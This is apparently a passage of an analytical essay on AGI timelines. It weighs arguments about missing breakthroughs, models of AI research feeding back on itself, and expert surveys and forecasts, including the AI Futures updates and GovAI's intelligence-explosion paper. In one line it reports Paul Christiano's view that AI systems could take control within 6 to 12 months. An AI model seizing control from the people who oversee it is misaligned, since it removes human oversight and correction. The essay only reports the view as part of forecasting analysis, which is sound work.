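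The limit can't be strict. Models already predict text better than people do, and companies now train them by reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so a model can be rewarded for a solution that no person has written down. Genewein and colleagues list recent results that go beyond copying, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with an added outside force, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that a computer can check. Some other items are candidates or proposals that experts may yet reject.

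Those examples come from fields where a program can check whether an answer is right. There may still be a ceiling on work that depends on judgement and that a program can't check, and it may well be below the best human level. Defenders of a new paradigm could accept this narrower claim. The missing ingredient would then be a way of learning without a reliable score, and it isn't obvious that this should be called agency.

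### What the new system would keep

Step 4 says the resulting system would keep the existing skills. This is true of Tyre's system but not of Byrnes's.

Of Tyre's three advantages, speed comes mostly from the chips, knowledge from the training text, and working memory from the transformer. A company could add a scaffold or a new kind of training to an existing model and keep all three, along with the model's weaknesses. A system with a new design would have to be trained on the text from scratch, and it might not have the transformer's working memory.

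Byrnes's system would start from random weights and inherit nothing from a language model. He doesn't think this matters, because he defines general intelligence as the ability to work things out rather than as a stock of knowledge. A new system might know nothing about cryptocurrency, but it could surpass the world's experts after a day of reading and experimenting, because it would think fast enough to fit months or years of thought into that day. He compares the result to a million fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann that can share their thoughts.

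So he reaches the conclusion of the four-step argument without steps 1 and 4. His argument requires very fast learning, but it doesn't matter whether networks already surpass people at vision, because the new system would learn to see for itself. He guesses that training from birth to adult level would take a couple of weeks, and assumes a speed-up over humans of at least 100-fold. At exactly 100-fold, 20 years of growing up would take about ten weeks, and finishing in two weeks would require a speed-up of about 500-fold. Either would be sudden by ordinary standards. But if the early versions were as inefficient as Greenblatt expects, training one to adult level could take years or require a whole data centre, and people would have time to notice what was coming.

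The two arguments therefore support a jump in different ways and can't simply be added together. Evidence that language models are gaining agency weakens both Tyre's claim that an insight is missing and Byrnes's premise that they never will. Evidence that they have stalled would support both arguments, but it wouldn't show whether the models' existing skills would be useful to whatever came next.

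### Whether AI research feeds back on itself

Progress could also speed up suddenly without a missing insight, if AI systems accelerate the research that improves them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* considers what would happen if AI could do all AI research. Companies could soon run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would become much faster. It would then keep accelerating only if the extra research done by better systems outweighed the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

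In a simplified model, the number of chips is fixed, so doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the amount of research done each year. Every doubling of efficiency requires the total research done so far to grow by a factor of k, so each doubling takes k/2 times as long as the one before. If k is 1.4, progress speeds up. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes about eight months and the one after that about six, and in theory an unlimited number of doublings fits into three and a third years. If k is 4, progress slows down, and the doublings take one year, then two, then four.

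Christiano remarked that an AI mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky rejected this, comparing self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons is a fixed multiple, k, of the last. The outcome changes completely at k = 1. If k is 0.999, a million neutrons shrink to about 45 after 10,000 generations, but if k is 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion. There is a mediocre stage, but it may be too short for anyone to benefit from the warning.

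Real research would differ from this calculation in several ways. Researchers need both ideas and computing power for experiments, and adding automated researchers without adding chips would leave each with less computing power. Genewein and colleagues note that such growth normally slows long before it becomes infinite, and that nobody knows where the slowdown would begin because the automation of AI research has only just started. METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had about doubled suggests some feedback exists, but a single doubling can't show whether k is above or below 2.

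Byrnes thinks feedback from automated AI research hardly matters. He uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the speed of improvement equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improving. People who expect a fast takeoff from language models think the difficulty is high but automated researchers will supply even more effort. Byrnes thinks the difficulty will be low once somebody has the right method, so a small team would be enough. He expects the resulting system to be superhuman at most other things by the time it can do excellent AI research.

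According to the four-step argument, language models lack an ability that the feedback depends on. An agent can make researchers faster, and might help them find a missing method sooner, even if it needs a person to choose the question and notice when an experiment has failed. But the number of researchers would still limit the pace until agents could do those tasks too, and by then most of the gap in agency would have closed.

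## Forecasts and expert surveys

Shortly before the release of GPT-4 in 2023, staff at Conjecture, an AI safety company, published a forecast that went further than the four-step argument. They gave a significant probability to AGI in less than five years and said they could think of no remaining obstacle that would take more than six months to overcome once somebody made the effort.

The five-year period ends in early 2028, and even then it will be hard to say whether the authors were wrong, because "significant" has no numerical threshold. The six-month claim is easier to check. The authors asked readers not to name obstacles in the comments, but one commenter, who had first worked on AI in 1979, wrote that there was at least one and that they had no idea how to solve it. After Ladish published *The Agency Overhang* that April, the commenter said this was the obstacle they had meant.

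Developers started working on agency at once, with AutoGPT and BabyAGI. METR's time horizons show that agency has since become a far smaller obstacle, but that took years rather than six months.

Other problems have lasted longer. Conjecture's post said that language models constantly make things up, and GPT-5 was still doing so two and a half years later. The post also listed robotics among the obstacles already overcome. A commenter objected that robots were nowhere near human motor control, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, also describes robotics as lagging. Conjecture's staff were right that progress would be fast, but they badly underestimated how long particular weaknesses would last.

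### Two surveys and a forecasting site

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the round of April and May 2026 defined AGI as a commercial system that meets two conditions:

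- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

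People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. Multiplying the two medians (0.8 × 0.5) gives about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50 per cent only around 2057. These figures are rough because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly. The panel was also predicting when it would agree that AGI had arrived, which could be years after the system exists. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after critics found an error in how it had presented a similar question.

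AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger group. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest round, for which AI Impacts collected answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading AI research venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

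The survey's main question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The year by which respondents gave this a 50 per cent chance has moved a long way:

| Survey round | 50 per cent date |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

When AI Impacts asked instead for the year all occupations would be fully automatable, the 2024 forecast was 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply ought to be able to do every occupation. The 56-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions is a good reason not to take either date literally. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large.

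In late July 2026, Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, listed October 2032 as the forecast date for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one. 80,000 Hours criticises the site's definition of AGI as too strict in one way and too loose in another. It requires skill with robots, which a system could lack and still do most office work, but it doesn't require long-horizon agency, so a system could meet it and be unable to do most remote jobs. The 2032 date is therefore nearly useless as evidence about step 3. The site also seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI.

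### AI Futures and its changing dates

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts narrower milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the three months to April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

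Kokotajlo brought forward his forecast for an automated coder partly because METR's newer results led him to estimate that time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and reduced the 80 per cent time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At one doubling every four months, that reduction alone brings the date forward by about six months.

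By August the group was openly unhappy with this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", or how many times faster AI makes a company's engineers. They assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast today, uplift minus one is 0.5. If it doubles every six months, it will reach 4 after eighteen months, and the engineers will be five times as fast. The forecaster still has to guess how much uplift corresponds to full automation.

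In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecast dates again after METR estimated in November that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From these estimates, the forecasters calculate that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which puts the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Unless companies deliberately slow down, they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

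These dates depend heavily on a single judgement about one company. If METR's figure turned out to be 1.3 instead of 2, much of the case for moving them earlier would disappear. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He thinks some people are overreacting and others are only now taking in what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in the debate with Yudkowsky, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take control within 6 to 12 months.

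### How much of the spread comes from definitions

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Event | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
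| Superforecasters on the institute's panel | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts on the institute's panel | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |

Some of the spread comes from different definitions. An automated coder has to write software, while the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI also has to outperform good lawyers, accountants and marketing managers. A forecaster could expect the coder in 2028 and the AGI in 2045 without contradicting any forecast in the table.

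But the different definitions don't fully explain the gap between the forecasts. AI Impacts asked about every task, including physical ones, which is a harder standard than the institute's. Its respondents still gave an earlier date, even though they answered in December 2024, when the best models were much weaker. Something else must contribute to the gap, such as who answered or how the questions were worded.

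How much the definition matters also depends on what a forecaster expects after the first milestone. Lifland and colleagues expect AI systems that do research to build better AI quickly, so in their forecasts AI that can automate all office work may follow within months of the superhuman AI researcher. Someone who doesn't expect this speedup would put decades between the same two events. A large part of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will speed up its own development, which readers can't tell from the published dates.

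### How good the forecasts have been

Experts have often underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3 per cent, and the experts at 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). One surprise proves little, since events with an 8.6 per cent chance do happen, but there have been others.

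In the spring of 2026, for example, the institute asked its panel to predict the longest 80 per cent time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so nearly all the growth that experts had expected over eight months took less than three weeks.

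*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, *AI #196* (thezvi) reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was 17.4 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement is the right one and that the proof holds. If they do, the problem was solved about fourteen years before the date in the forecast.

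Forecasters can underestimate test scores without predicting that AGI will arrive later than it does. Coding agents have improved far more than the number of finished programs people release has grown, so a forecaster could be much too cautious about benchmarks but roughly right about AI's effects at work.

Errors in the opposite direction are common too, especially among people who run AI companies. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* cites Elon Musk's prediction in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. That prediction was wrong, at least by the definition on which GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and about a year remains for that to happen.

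The AI Futures Project's forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Its forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, and *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had, in large part because they expected AI to speed up research less before that point. METR's November estimate contradicted that expectation within a year. According to thezvi, Kokotajlo had given only about a 4 per cent chance to the acceleration that has happened.

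Newspapers made the 2025 change look larger than it was. Lifland complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several compared the group's old most likely year with its new median. The most likely year and the median can be far apart even in one forecast. Someone who gives 2027 a 15 per cent chance, more than any other year, and spreads most of the rest over the 2030s has a most likely year of 2027 and a median in the 2030s.

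*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out that a crowd's median forecast can move because different people are answering, even if nobody has changed their mind. This makes the record of a few named forecasters more informative than their small number might suggest. Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their minds twice in two years and published their reasons.

### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

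A large group of researchers published GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* on 28 September 2026. The group includes deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The researchers from AI companies signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

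An intelligence explosion here means the compression of years of AI progress into months or less. Automated researchers would cause it by improving their successors, a feedback loop that Forethought also considers. Only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced models, and full automation could add the equivalent of millions.

GovAI's summary of the paper gives no probability for this. The paper says preliminary evidence suggests the feedback could overcome obstacles such as diminishing returns. InfoCom, citing Axios, reports that the paper also says hardware limits, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent the process. According to the paper, "some experts" expect full automation of AI research within a few years.

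Someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent and someone who puts it at 80 per cent might both sign a statement that something *could* happen, since either figure would justify the preparations the paper recommends. The list of names is therefore good evidence that the possibility is serious but poor evidence of how likely it is. The paper also recommends requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their models are improving, which would let outsiders check forecasts like those of Lifland and colleagues without relying on one assessment of one company.

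The explosion also doesn't require the advance that step 3 predicts. It requires AI that can do all the research, and the authors leave open whether that takes a new method. In discussions of the AI Futures forecasts, people often name "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying, as the main reason the research still needs humans. A lack of research taste matches what went wrong with the rejected conference papers, and research taste isn't agency in Ladish's sense.

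### How many advances are missing

Surveys usually ask when AGI will arrive and leave out whether it needs a breakthrough. Cybernews, a news site, asked about both in an October 2026 online survey of 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4 per cent thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 per cent thought current methods were enough, and 26.2 per cent thought they might be. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 69.6 per cent thought superintelligence would require a breakthrough.

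The same people also estimated when AGI would arrive, which Cybernews defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of these people, 22.3 per cent said it already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, and 19.4 per cent expected it in three to five.

Together, these answers are the closest thing to a poll on step 3. The percentages correspond to 54 people who thought a breakthrough was necessary and 68 who thought AGI was already here or at most five years away. Since there were only 103 respondents, at least 19 must have given both answers, and the true number could be much larger. If nobody thought that AGI already existed and still needed a breakthrough, then at least 18 per cent of respondents expect a breakthrough within five years.

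With only 103 respondents, though, the 52.4 per cent could easily be ten points off, even if they were typical of researchers. A larger survey for a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence found more doubt about current methods, with about three quarters of its 475 respondents saying that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That question covered only whether scaling is enough, so a person who expects ten more advances would give the same answer as a person who expects one.

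Well-known researchers disagree about the number and about what is missing:

- Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in late 2025 that he suspected one or two more big breakthroughs would be needed, close to the upper end of Yudkowsky's 2023 guess.
- Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks agents need about a decade of work. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in October 2025 what the bottlenecks were, he answered "Actually making it work", as FutureSearch (2025) quotes him. He went on to list several weaknesses, including continual learning and the use of computers.
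- Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told Patel in September 2025 that language models were a dead end because they have no goals of their own and don't learn from experience.
- Yann LeCun also thinks language models aren't a viable path to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in September 2026.
- Ilya Sutskever expects a new age of research, without giving a number.

Only Hassabis's answer fits step 3 well, and he doesn't say that the missing breakthrough would supply agency. Sutton's complaint about goals comes closest to step 2. But he and LeCun want to replace language models, so a system built their way might not inherit the skills that step 4 relies on. Karpathy's list looks more like years of engineering. All five have research programmes, companies or reputations that depend on the answer.

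Cannell and Byrnes both allow for AGI by the early 2030s, but only Byrnes thinks it needs an undiscovered method. Surveyors who recorded only their dates could count both as support for "within years". To test step 3, they would have to ask each person how likely AGI is by a given year with current methods, how likely it is with exactly one new method, and what ability that method would add.

Even those answers would be limited, because researchers know much less about when somebody will have a new idea than about what current models can't do. Their opinion that something is missing still deserves weight, because they know a lot about those models' limits.
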